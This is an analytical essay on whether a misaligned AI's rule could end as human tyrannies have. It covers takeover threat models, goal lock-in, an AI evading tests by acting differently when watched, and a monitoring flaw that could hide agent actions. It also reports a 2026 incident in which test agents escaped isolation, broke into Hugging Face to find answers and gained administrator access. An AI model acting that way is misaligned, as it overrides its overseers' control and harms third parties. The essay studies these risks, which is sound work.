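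West Germany and Japan recovered much faster from even greater destruction. By 1945 Allied bombing had burned out most of their large cities, and foreign armies governed both countries. Within ten years each had a democratic constitution, an elected government and its sovereignty back, and by the end of the 1950s both were producing more per person than before the war. Both had advantages that Somalia lacked. The occupiers had enough soldiers to keep order, and the Cold War gave them a strong motive to spend money on their former enemies. The fighting had killed millions, but many of the officials, engineers and teachers who knew how to run a modern state had survived. Both countries also had elected parliaments before their dictatorships, so older voters and politicians remembered how one worked.

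The contrast suggests that a society's recovery depends less on how much it lost than on what remained. Buildings were fairly easy to replace, but trained people and a government that others would obey were much harder. The German and Japanese recoveries also needed help from outside the catastrophe, which the United States was able and willing to give. The American and United Nations troops who went into Somalia in the early 1990s also had the means to help, but they left by 1995 after taking casualties.

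### What nobody got back

By the late 1950s, Hiroshima had about as many inhabitants as before the atomic bomb. But about 140,000 people had died there by the end of 1945, and the city grew again because others were born or moved in. China's population had passed its old level by 1963, a couple of years after the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which between 15 and 45 million people died. Both would count as full recoveries if measured only by total population.

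Governments have tried to make up for some losses. West Germany agreed in 1952 to pay compensation to Israel and to Jewish organisations, and German governments have made payments to survivors ever since. Courts and museums still return paintings and houses to the heirs of people the Nazis robbed. These measures can restore property, and they acknowledge a wrong, an acknowledgement many survivors valued. The money and property went to survivors and to relatives of the dead.

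Peoples and languages can disappear even where many individuals survive, and the loss may continue long after the responsible government has gone. The Ubykh lived on the Black Sea coast around what is now Sochi. In 1864, at the end of a long war of conquest in the Caucasus, the Russian army drove out almost all of them, along with hundreds of thousands of their Circassian neighbours. Many died on the way. The survivors scattered across the Ottoman Empire and gradually took up the languages of the more numerous Circassians and Turks around them. Linguists travelled to Turkey to record Ubykh, which had more than 80 consonants and only two or three vowels. Their most important teacher was Tevfik Esenç, who had learned it from his grandparents in a village near the Sea of Marmara. He died in October 1992, and nobody since has spoken it as a first language.

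The Tsarist government that expelled the Ubykh fell in 1917, 75 years before Esenç died. The Soviet government that followed fell in December 1991, ten months before his death. The Ubykh language continued to decline throughout, and neither change of government could help, because by then the families who might have passed it on were living in another country and speaking a different language to their children.

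A lost language can sometimes be revived. Esenç left recordings, stories and material for a dictionary, and people of Ubykh descent in Turkey could in principle learn the language from them. Enthusiasts revived Cornish more than a century after its last native speakers died, and several hundred people now speak it. Less can be recovered when fewer records survive. Aboriginal people in Tasmania have built a single new language, palawa kani, from what colonists happened to record of several lost ones. Its users value it, but nobody knows how close it is to what any of their ancestors spoke.

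### A narrower premise

The historical record supports the claim that every human tyranny so far has left someone, somewhere, who could try to set up a new government, whether a general, a party official, a crowd or an invading army. The new government was often no better. The claim holds even for North Korea, whose people are still there and whose neighbours could help them rebuild. It does not hold for the dead, or for the speakers of Ubykh, whose number gradually fell to none. The contrast between human misrule and a misaligned AI's rule does not need the premise that human misrule always ends, which is too strong.

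A country that gets several chances at democracy will probably achieve it at least once, even if each chance is slightly worse than even. Geddes and colleagues found that a little under half of fallen autocracies give way to democracy. If the share is 45 percent, the chance that four in a row all give way to new autocracies is 0.55⁴, or about 9 percent. If each autocracy lasts 14 years, the country has about a 91 percent chance of at least one spell of democracy within 56 years. That is within a lifetime, but it may be too late for people who were already middle-aged at the start.

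A supporter of the comparison can object, largely correctly, that the attempts are not independent. The conditions that made one attempt fail, such as poverty, a politicised army or old hatreds between groups, are usually still there for the next. Haiti's leaders lost power in a dozen coups before the American occupation of 1915, and none of the coups produced a stable democracy. In a country like that, the chance of success per attempt might be 5 percent instead of 45, and the average wait would then be 20 regimes, or 280 years at 14 years each. For the people living through it, the only difference from permanent misrule would be that their descendants might see it end.

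## Whether the causes that ended human tyrannies would end an AI's rule

Human tyrannies have ended when soldiers and officials turned on the ruler, the ruler died of old age, foreign armies drove the ruler out, new technology undermined the values the ruler stood for, or crowds forced the ruler from power. An AI's rule would end the same way only if at least one of these causes also worked against an AI.

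A ruler's hazard rate, meaning the chance per year that his rule ends given that it has lasted so far, is roughly the sum of the hazards from each cause. An imaginary dictator might face a 4 percent chance each year of being removed by insiders, a 2 percent chance of losing power through age, and a 2 percent chance of losing it for any other reason. His total hazard would be 8 percent a year, which gives an average reign of 12.5 years.

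An AI that escaped all but one of these causes could still fall to the remaining one. If that cause had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending the AI's rule each year, the rule would last a thousand years on average. Anyone arguing that an AI could rule for millions of years therefore has to address every cause, including the unlikely ones.

| Cause | How it brought human rulers down | What an AI would need to escape it |
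|---|---|---|
| Defection | The people who carried out the ruler's orders stopped obeying or seized power themselves | Subordinate machines that keep its goals |
| Ageing and succession | Death or frailty put someone with other views in charge | Replaceable hardware and stored copies of itself |
| Foreign intervention | Outsiders invaded, or their example made officials lose faith | No comparable power outside its control |
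| New technology and values | Inventions strengthened rival groups or spread rival ideas | A lead too large for any invention to overturn |
| Popular revolt | More people rose up than the government could or would suppress | Enough loyal machines to watch and overpower them |

### The people a ruler cannot do without

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik starts, as Popper did, from a dictator's dependence on other people. Both the allies who share his power and the soldiers who repress everyone else can turn on him. No court can make a dictator keep his promises to his allies, so a coup may be their only protection if he starts taking their share of power. Soldiers strong enough to crush an uprising can also replace the government.

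Svolik counts 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed 32 and foreign intervention 16. In *How Tyrants Fall*, the political scientist Marcel Dirsus similarly argues that a dictator's main task is to keep a small group of generals, advisers and relatives loyal, because these people are most able to destroy him. Dirsus thinks most dictators are rational, though they may seem insane.

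A dictator can protect himself by promoting loyal people over able ones, but less competent subordinates let more bad decisions through. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how this problem grows. Repression makes a dictator safer for the moment, but it also gives him more to lose if he falls. He therefore cares even more about loyalty, and the decisions get worse, which can lead to his defeat by outsiders. The paper's examples of bad decisions include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's aggression against Kuwait.

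An AI ruler whose soldiers, police and officials were machines would face defection only if those machines had goals of their own. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that automating these jobs with AI systems that share the regime's goal would eliminate coups by essential supporters. The ruler also wouldn't have to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, since a copy of a capable AI is as capable as the original.

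But copies would share the original's blind spots. A loyal general can see that his leader's plan is mad, even if he is afraid to say so, whereas a thousand copies of one AI might all find the plan sensible. So an AI could still ruin itself through bad judgment. However, human dictators who misjudged a war usually fell only when a strong enemy exploited the mistake, and an AI that already controlled the world would have no such enemy.

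### How much difference death makes

Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, report a disagreement about whether Stalin would still be ruling Russia if his programme to make himself immortal had worked. Bryan Caplan, an earlier guest on their podcast, put the chance at 80 percent. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed because he had tried to measure how much ageing contributes to the fall of dictators.

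Sandberg fitted a Cox proportional hazards model to databases of political leaders. The model estimates how the risk of losing power changes with time in office, and how much other factors, such as the leader's age, multiply that risk. He then used it to simulate a world in which authoritarian leaders do not age. They stayed in power four years longer on average than in the real world, where the average is about 12 years or more.

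The gain is small because few dictators die of natural causes. According to Sandberg, most lose power to other dangerous people around them. A new dictator is in great danger because he has many enemies. The danger declines as he removes his rivals, stays fairly low for a while and then slowly rises, partly because he is getting old.

The result is almost the same for the imaginary dictator with an 8 percent hazard. Without the 2 points that come from ageing, his hazard is 6 percent and his average reign grows from 12.5 years to about 16.7. But the benefit of not ageing depends on what else threatens him. If insiders were no danger, removing ageing would cut his hazard from 4 percent to 2 percent and lengthen his average reign from 25 years to 50, a gain of 25 years instead of about four. Sandberg's estimate is a good reason to doubt that death is the main limit on human dictators, but an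 AI with no dangerous insiders would gain much more from not ageing.

An average can also hide a few extreme cases. If 98 out of 100 dictators gained nothing from immortality and the other two each ruled for an extra 200 years, the average gain would be only four years.

When a dictator dies in office, his regime usually carries on. *When Dictators Die* (2016), an article in the Journal of Democracy, noted that 11 of the world's 55 dictators were at least 69 years old, but offered little hope that this would lead to democracy. According to a university summary of the article, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a ruler who stays in office until his death has usually kept his followers loyal, and they want to agree on a successor quickly so that they don't lose their privileges. The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65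 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. He is testing several explanations, including better medicine and better strategies for holding on to power.

These findings seem to refute most of Caplan's view that succession is the weak point of totalitarian states, but they partly address different questions from his. Sandberg studied how long one person stays in power, and the Journal of Democracy article examined whether the regime survives him. Caplan was also interested in how the regime behaves afterward. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power for almost forty years after Stalin died, but it killed far fewer people in that time than it had under him.

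One participant in an Econlib book-club discussion, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, suggested that successors are often milder because a founding dictator eliminates anyone nearly as ruthless as he is, leaving nobody equally brutal to succeed him. This participant thought that a family dynasty like North Korea's might avoid this by raising an heir to be brutal. Another was not sure that choosing rulers by descent is a good way to get efficient brutality.

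Caplan argues that a totalitarian state's future leaders must learn from freer countries but lose commitment when they do. In his Econlib post, he therefore warns that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession", and that the great political danger is movement towards world government, which would remove the freer countries.

An AI that had taken over the world would not need an heir, and there would be no freer country for its subordinates to admire. Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, contrasts such an AI with North Korea, where each new leader brought a new personality, new health problems and a different level of competence despite the regime's efforts to stay the same. It expects a digital ruler to avoid such variation, much as an operating system behaves consistently after someone replaces the hardware. That comparison is of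 limited help, because a ruler, unlike an operating system, has to learn from the world around it.

### Foreign armies and foreign examples

Foreign powers can bring down a regime by invading its country, as the Allies did in Germany. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their native allies destroyed it. Foreigners can also change a country without conquering it. Japan's rulers almost completely suppressed guns for a long time, which they could do because the country was isolated. The arrival of an American fleet in 1853 gave them good reason to rearm.

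*AGI and Lock-in* treats these cases as evidence about a world divided into separate countries. A world government would have no foreigners to invade it or to show its officials a better way of living. The paper argues that the absence of such a government from history is weak evidence about the future, because nobody could have built one until quite recently. Its argument requires only that a world government would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted one.

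An AI that had taken over the whole world would by definition have no foreign enemies on Earth. An AI that had seized one country, or that shared the world with other AIs, could still be defeated by outside rivals, as Hitler was. Someone who argues that an AI's rule would be permanent where human misrule has not been therefore can't describe the AI's rise to power as gradual and contested and then assume it has no rivals.

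In the comments on *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader raised the possibility of several competing powers. The respondent said that competition could prevent lock-in, but that it might also end with the rivals setting up a shared institution to enforce a compromise, or with each of them becoming stable behind strong defences. The respondent gave no more than a "non-trivial" probability to any of these outcomes, and admitted that this was largely because nobody had made a great argument for a particular alternative.

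### Inventions that favour other values

Technology can change which values succeed. Farming allowed many people to live close together, which favoured hierarchy, so societies probably became more willing to accept it. Inventions can also help ideas spread. The printing press, for example, played a significant part in the spread of Protestantism, and so weakened a church that had dominated western Europe for centuries.

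Finnveden and colleagues give two reasons why new inventions might stop shifting power from one group to another. At some point people or AIs may have made all the major inventions there are to make. Well before that, a ruler might have such a large lead that no invention could help a weak group overtake it. They also expect an AI's values to limit its behaviour much less than a human's do. Aristocrats who looked down on trade could lose power to merchants, but an AI with very strange goals could trade, fight or do research as well as any other AI if that served those goals.

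The argument about a large lead is persuasive for weapons that take factories to build, because a dominant ruler has more factories. It is less persuasive for computer security, where one discovery can sometimes defeat a much richer opponent. Finnveden and colleagues say this is their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant institution would need. They think some hacks may cause worldwide problems only if power is very centralised. An AI that ran all its armies and power stations on copies of the same software might be exposed to such a hack.

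### Crowds

The economist Ludwig von Mises believed that even an autocrat has to give people what they want, and that any statesman who antagonises public opinion will fail (discussed in Caplan 2008). The history of revolts suggests that this depends on whether the soldiers obey. In December 1989 a crowd in Bucharest turned on Nicolae Ceaușescu, the army changed sides within days, and a firing squad shot him on Christmas Day. Six months earlier, Chinese troops had obeyed orders to clear protesters from the centre of Beijing, and the Communist Party still governs China. An AI whose soldiers were loyal machines could expect revolts against it to end as the Beijing protests did.

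The AI could also try to stop revolts before they began. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a separate AI watches each person all the time, and they give figures from which the cost can be estimated. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly six times world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. If it fell tenfold per decade, the same surveillance would cost about $7 trillion a year after twenty years, or about 6 percent of today's world output. An economy full of AI workers would probably be much larger, so surveillance would take a smaller share of its output.

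They doubt that a dominant institution would need to go nearly that far. It would have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or a rival power, and from escaping into space to found a civilisation of their own. It might not have to censor anyone, since ideas are dangerous to a human dictator mainly because they can spread to his soldiers.

That leaves natural disasters, which have sometimes weakened human governments by ruining harvests. *AGI and Lock-in* quotes Toby Ord's estimate that natural events have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If that rate stayed constant, the average wait for one would be a million years. AI systems should be safer than humans, because they don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power or stored energy during the years of darkness after an asteroid impact.

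### Keeping a goal unchanged

So an AI with complete dominance and loyal machines could escape all five causes. But its own goals might still change after it took power. *AGI and Lock-in*, first posted online in October 2022, also gives the most detailed argument that an AI could prevent this.

They start with how to record a goal. Writing is a poor way to do it, because later readers can't ask the writers about new cases. Nobody can find out, for example, what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about moral problems created by new technology. The founders of an institution could instead spend years explaining their aims to an AI, working through many awkward cases, and then save a copy of it. Later generations could run that copy and ask for its judgment.

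The saved copy has to survive without errors, and digital storage makes this fairly easy. Suppose each stored bit, a 0 or a 1, has a 1 percent chance of flipping in a given year. If three copies are kept and the majority value is trusted, that value is wrong only if at least two copies flip. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. With five copies, at least three have to flip, and the chance falls to about 0.001 percent. Each extra pair of copies makes an error roughly thirty times less likely.

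Someone also has to regularly repair the copies that disagree with the majority. With yearly repairs, a bit stored in five copies would go wrong about once in 100,000 years. After a century without repairs, each copy would have about a 43 percent chance of being wrong, and a majority vote among three of them would be wrong about 40 percent of the time.

Real hardware is much more reliable than this. In the comments on *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (about a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years. The answer assumed daily repairs and a published failure rate for computer memory of about 1.5 flips per 100 billion bits per day. A bit kept in one copy would have only a 0.4 percent chance of surviving a billion years unchanged. Three copies of each bit would probably still leave about a million errors in the petabyte, but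 five would give a 99.99 percent chance of none.

Voting among copies doesn't help if an earthquake destroys the building that holds them all, so the reply added five separate sites. If each site had a 0.1 percent chance of disaster on any day, and somebody replaced the lost data within a day, the chance that at least one site was always working would be about 99.96 percent over a billion years. This would take a total of 25 petabytes of storage for every petabyte of data. The reader wondered whether a civilisation that used 24/25 of its storage for backups would lose out to less careful rivals. It would if it protected all its data this way, but it might need to do so only for a few important files, such as the minds that make its main decisions.

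The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that someone always supplies electricity and replaces old machines. Given a working AI civilisation, both assumptions are reasonable for small hardware faults, but not for sabotage or for a fault in the repair program, which would affect every copy at once.

### Why perfect copies can still change their minds

Digital error correction can keep a file unchanged, but an AI ruler has to learn about the world to govern it, and learning changes the system that learns. When a convinced communist reads a book and loses her faith, her memory is intact and her mind has responded normally to new information. Error correction would not prevent the same thing in an AI, because it only repairs accidental changes to data.

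How serious this problem is depends on how AI systems hold their goals. If the goal sat in a separate part of the system, which the rest used but never altered, backups could protect that part and mostly solve the problem. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that the values of humans, the only general intelligence anyone has been able to study, seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AIs are similar, it is hard to be confident that new experience would never shift their values.

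They do see reasons to expect less drift in AIs than in people. Human values change with hunger, age and social pressure, probably because such changes were useful to our ancestors. Developers who understood how training shapes an AI's goals could leave these causes out. It is also unclear why training would make a system prone to changing its goals if it already aimed at almost exactly what its trainers rewarded.

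An AI's goal can become unclear even if the AI stays loyal. For example, an AI might have to obey the members of a council. If the members later make digital copies of themselves and the copies disagree, the AI has to decide which ones count as members. Its concept of a "member" no longer fits the situation, even though its instructions haven't changed. Finnveden and colleagues think problems like this are especially difficult.

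*AGI and Lock-in* proposes several remedies. The simplest is to reset AI systems often, so that none runs long enough to stray far from a tested state. For important decisions, the institution would start up a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needed to know and ask for its verdict. But this briefing may itself alter the copy's mind. After ten thousand years, the world would probably be so different that a fresh copy would need a very long briefing before it could judge anything.

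To reduce this risk, the institution could run many copies, give them the facts and arguments in different orders, and take a vote. This works well against random drift, for the same reason it works for bits. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of reaching a corrupted judgment, a majority of five copies would do so only about 0.001 percent of the time. But copies of the same mind are likely to share weaknesses. If there is a 1 percent chance that the briefing contains an argument that misleads all of them, the vote will go wrong about 1 percent of the time, however many copies vote.

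Supervision and testing might catch some of these shared errors. Less experienced AIs could check the work of more experienced ones and examine summaries of their reasoning for anything the original would have rejected. But a capable AI that had drifted might notice it was being watched, and misbehave only when it saw something its testers could not have produced, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody knows how to factorise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest putting an AI under close supervision whenever such an input appears, and inspecting its internal computations to see whether it is trying to work out if it is being tested. They think an institution willing to pay enough could more likely than not build AIs transparent enough for this, but they describe the uncertainty as significant.

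The last remedy is to avoid thinking about dangerous subjects. An institution that feared drift in its values enough could stop all philosophical inquiry, and if necessary all technological progress, so that it never had to apply its old values to a new situation.

A reader commenting on *AGI and Lock-in* objected that it is hard to see how anyone could build a filter that blocks all dangerous reasoning. In the reader's example, a civilisation is devoted to maximising pleasure, and one of its AIs finds what looks like a way to produce twice as much. The argument for it has a subtle flaw that all the civilisation's AIs are prone to miss, so they end up producing something else. A ban on philosophy would not have stopped them, because they would see this as engineering. The reply was that an institution could be "unreasonably conservative", keeping most AIs to narrow jobs and letting a few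 work on technology, although this seemed a bad idea. The reader answered that new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely. The reader added that the waste matters as much as the feasibility, because few rulers would lock in a goal if the only way to do it lost 99 percent of what the goal could have achieved.

A ruler could stagnate and still keep power if it had no competitors, but not if it had them, for the reasons Hanson gives. Humans ruled by a stagnant AI might be stuck that way for as long as the Earth remains habitable.

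Continued reflection might also lead very different minds to similar conclusions. *AGI and Lock-in* mentions that this might happen if there are moral truths to discover, and accepts that its main claim would then be false for any institution that kept doing philosophy. This would be the most hopeful kind of drift for people living under a misaligned AI, since the AI might reform itself. Nobody has shown that it is likely, and an AI that foresaw such a change might prevent it to protect its present goals.

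The paper calls the steps about storing information and resisting outside disruption "solid", but expresses somewhat less certainty about aligning AIs with a goal and keeping them aligned. It identifies no credible objection to total stability, though it can't rule out every source of drift. It expresses especially high confidence that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could do so even while stagnating completely. It judges that stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible if aliens don't intervene, and puts its feasibility at no less than 20 percent.

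### When the ruler exists because alignment failed

These judgments assume that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and that it can produce AI systems that reliably share its goals, which means someone has solved the alignment problem. A misaligned AI exists because its makers did not solve that problem. Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world if alignment fails, but they explicitly decline to discuss whether stable institutions would be possible after that.

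A commenter on *AGI and Lock-in* noticed a related tension, since people who warn about AI usually stress that humans can't control its goals, while those who fear lock-in assume that humans can. The reply was that pessimists tend to agree that alignment could be solved with enough time and effort, but doubt that people will have enough time before someone builds a dangerous system.

To become more capable, a misaligned AI may have to train a successor, and it would want the successor to share its goals. If nobody, including the AI, understands how training produces goals, the successor could be misaligned with the AI, just as the AI was with its makers.

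An AI ruler would have some advantages over people in aligning its subordinates. It could run exact copies of itself, which would start with the same goals because they are the same program. Once dominant, it could also spend centuries on the problem. *AGI and Lock-in* lists several reasons why lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment, and most of them would apply to an AI ruler as well. AIs at roughly human level would be enough to run the institution. They could be less efficient than unaligned AIs, because a dominant ruler could ban those. Their goals would also only have to be similar enough to the ruler's.

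Copying might not be enough if the AI's goal refers to itself. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that digital copies of a person could come into conflict because each would care about its own happiness. A misaligned AI's copies could conflict in the same way. If training had left the AI wanting its own score to be as high as possible, each copy would want a high score for itself, and the copies could fight over the machines that set the scores. If the AI instead wanted there to be as many steel bridges as possible, its copies could all work together. A misaligned AI could have either sort of goal.

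The AI would also have the advantage of time only after it had won. Until then it would have to deal with human governments, its developers and perhaps other AIs, some of which might be improving quickly. It could train a more powerful successor and risk that the successor wouldn't share its goals, or stay as it was and risk losing to its rivals. Caplan's totalitarian states face much the same choice when they decide how much their future leaders may learn from abroad. An AI that won by a wide margin could avoid this choice, but one that won narrowly might have done so by building successors it didn't fully trust. It would then have something like Svolik's problem, because those subordinates would be strong enough to replace it.

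Drift might divide an AI regime rather than slowly change its ruler's mind. One reply to *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that errors could split a coordinated civilisation into quarrelling factions, much as cancer harms an animal, and that a united enemy could then conquer it. People would benefit only if they could still act as that enemy.

The asymmetry's second premise, that a misaligned AI's rule would not end, is therefore well supported only for an AI that has complete dominance and has solved the alignment problem its makers failed to solve. For other misaligned AIs, the premise is a guess. But an AI's rule could be far from permanent and still outlast everyone it was imposed on. To have an even chance of ruling for a million years, an AI would have to keep its yearly chance of losing power, from all causes combined, below about 1 in 1.4 million. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, because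 its goals might change or its subordinates might stop obeying it, the AI would still have about a 90 percent chance of being in power a century after its takeover.

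## Whether people could survive a takeover and regain control

An AI could lose power without people regaining it, since another AI might take its place. People will regain a say in how the world is run only if some of them survive until an opportunity comes and are able to use it. Their chances depend on how much control they have already lost, and we can divide that loss into four stages.

| Stage | What people still have | What regaining control would take |
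|---|---|---|
| Some AI systems act outside control | Everything those systems run on, such as chips, buildings and electricity | Noticing the problem and switching the systems off |
| People and AI contest control | Part of the economy and the armed forces, and skills the AI needs | Acting together before the AI can do without them |
| AI holds power and no longer needs human labour | Their lives, on terms the AI sets | The AI's consent, or its collapse while people can still run a society |
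| People are extinct | Nothing | Nothing would be enough |

At each stage, people lose what they relied on at the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that people reverse 95 percent of losses of control at the first stage, half of the remaining ones at the second, and 2 percent of those still left at the third. About one loss in 40 would then be permanent (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.98). Halving the failures at the first stage would halve that figure, while doubling people's chances at the third would barely change it. The later chances might be worse than early incidents suggest, because an AI that has already evaded its developers is probably better than average at evasion. An AI might also skip a stage.

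### A loss of control that people reversed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It meant to isolate the agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from the internet and mostly from one another, but they found ways around both restrictions. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI (2026) described the agents as "hyperfocused" on solving the test.

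Hugging Face's security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected and stopped the activity on its systems, and the company announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network only on 19 July and connected it with the Hugging Face break-in the next day. By then the attacking agents had gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI stopped the tests and, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, shut down the service it used for training. It also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had done most of the damage.

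OpenAI could have acted sooner. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how significant this was. They fixed that problem, and the tests resumed. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings.

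In August OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. It promised to resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

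That pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded, and the company repaired the flaws they used. Later in October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

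People ended a real but limited loss of control about nine days after the break-in began. They could do this because OpenAI owned the machines its agents ran on and Hugging Face could lock intruders out of its own. The agents were also trying to cheat on a test, which gave them much less reason to resist a shutdown than an AI that wants to rule would have. The incident is therefore good evidence that people can recover at the first stage, but almost no evidence about whether they could remove an entrenched AI ruler.

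Even this recovery did not restore everything that was lost. Some agents copied private evaluation data into a public data set. The company could take the data down, but nobody can rule out that someone kept a copy.

People would also have to succeed every time. In a speech reported in the Hindustan Times article *‘Significant loss of control’*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked developers, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" If people had a 99 percent chance of reversing each serious incident, they would have about a 60 percent chance of reversing 50 in a row. That assumes they learn nothing from earlier incidents, which is too pessimistic, and that the AI systems don't improve, which is too optimistic. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of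 control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

### When control is contested

"Loss of control" can mean something temporary or something close to permanent. In September 2026, the first report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI used the term for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, which could last only an afternoon. The January 2025 International AI Safety Report reserved it for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it. The July incident arguably meets the first definition but not the second. A forecast that loss of control is likely therefore might not be a forecast that it would last.

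Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described something between the two. In September 2026 he warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with "a persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). No single company could switch off such a swarm, because it would run on millions of people's machines. But people would still operate the power stations and make the chips. They could disconnect networks, wipe computers and rebuild from clean copies if enough countries and companies acted together.

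People would also have to know that they had an opponent. In November 2026, after disruptions at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and other large organisations, the US homeland security secretary said a technology contact of his believed superintelligence could be responsible. Investigations instead pointed to technical problems, such as a router installation and a software bug. An AI contesting control would have good reason to make its attacks look like technical faults, and governments that had investigated many false alarms might be slow to believe that an attack was real.

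An AI at this stage might not use force at all. Bales points out that force has drawbacks for an AI that still needs human labour or has reason to fear people. People might retaliate with whatever AI systems they still controlled, or ally with one powerful AI against another. Such an AI could find it safer to pay people for their work, as countries often trade for goods they might have tried to seize. Trade can also make war less attractive, because both sides would lose the benefits of trading.

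People living under this arrangement might keep a good deal of power, but only while the AI needed them. If it spent its earnings on robots and power plants, it could become independent of them without breaking any contracts. People would then have the best chance of resisting while the AI was paying well and keeping its promises, when most of them would see little reason to resist.

### Losing control without a seizure

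People could also reach the third stage without passing through the second. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen even if no AI tried to seize power.

They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems cannot run without people. Workers currently receive about 60 percent of American national income, and consumers account for around 70 percent of spending, so firms have to attract both. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even a dictator has some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in schooling to promote growth, and both countries became democracies within two generations.

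If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on using people will lose business to those that don't. A government that insists on human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. As wages shrink, people have less influence as consumers, and a state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less need to please its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that depend on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people.

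This dependence protects people less as their work provides less of the state's revenue. Suppose a state raises 60 of every 100 units of revenue from its people's work, and oppressing them would halve their output. Oppression would cost the state 30 units. If their work provided only 2 units, the same oppression would cost 1, and the state might save more than that by closing the schools.

Kulveit and colleagues offer an explanation of why human misrule has ended. They acknowledge that human systems have produced genocide and other horrors, but argue that these systems always relied on people, who kept some influence over them, and that they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. The claim about collapse is too strong, since North Korea's government survived the famine of the 1990s. But even that government depends on human soldiers and farmers, whom a government run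 and defended by machines would not need.

In the milder form of the outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps on a guaranteed income, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions. In the absolute form, people cannot afford land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them. During the earlier, milder stage, people could still use what influence they had to regain control, but they might see no need to. By the time they were hungry, they would have a strong reason to act but very little influence left.

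If people lost control through a century of small, individually sensible decisions, nobody could point to the day it happened. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as one without a single defining event, so much of the work of managing it has to come later, by regulating how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. Opponents would lack the date, culprit and demand that a coup gives them, and reversing any one decision might make a country poorer without restoring much control.

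Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human control "effectively irreversible" and argue that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. They think that making every AI do what its designers intended wouldn't be enough, because competition would still push firms and governments to replace people. In that case, AI rule would be permanent even though no AI was misaligned.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks this account leaves out politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but hardly any that slows it down. Jedlička objects that their society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although new technology has provoked conflict throughout history. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but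 people decide whether to walk through it. People also react to what they expect a technology to do, not only to what it has already done. Just as a panic can break a sound bank, fear of losing control to AI could cause an upheaval before AI could take control.

The events of 2026 support both sides. Lawmakers and technical experts demanded that companies slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic said they wanted a slower pace too, which is the kind of reaction Jedlička expects. But President Trump replied that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. His reply is an example of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even though he was the person best placed to resist it.

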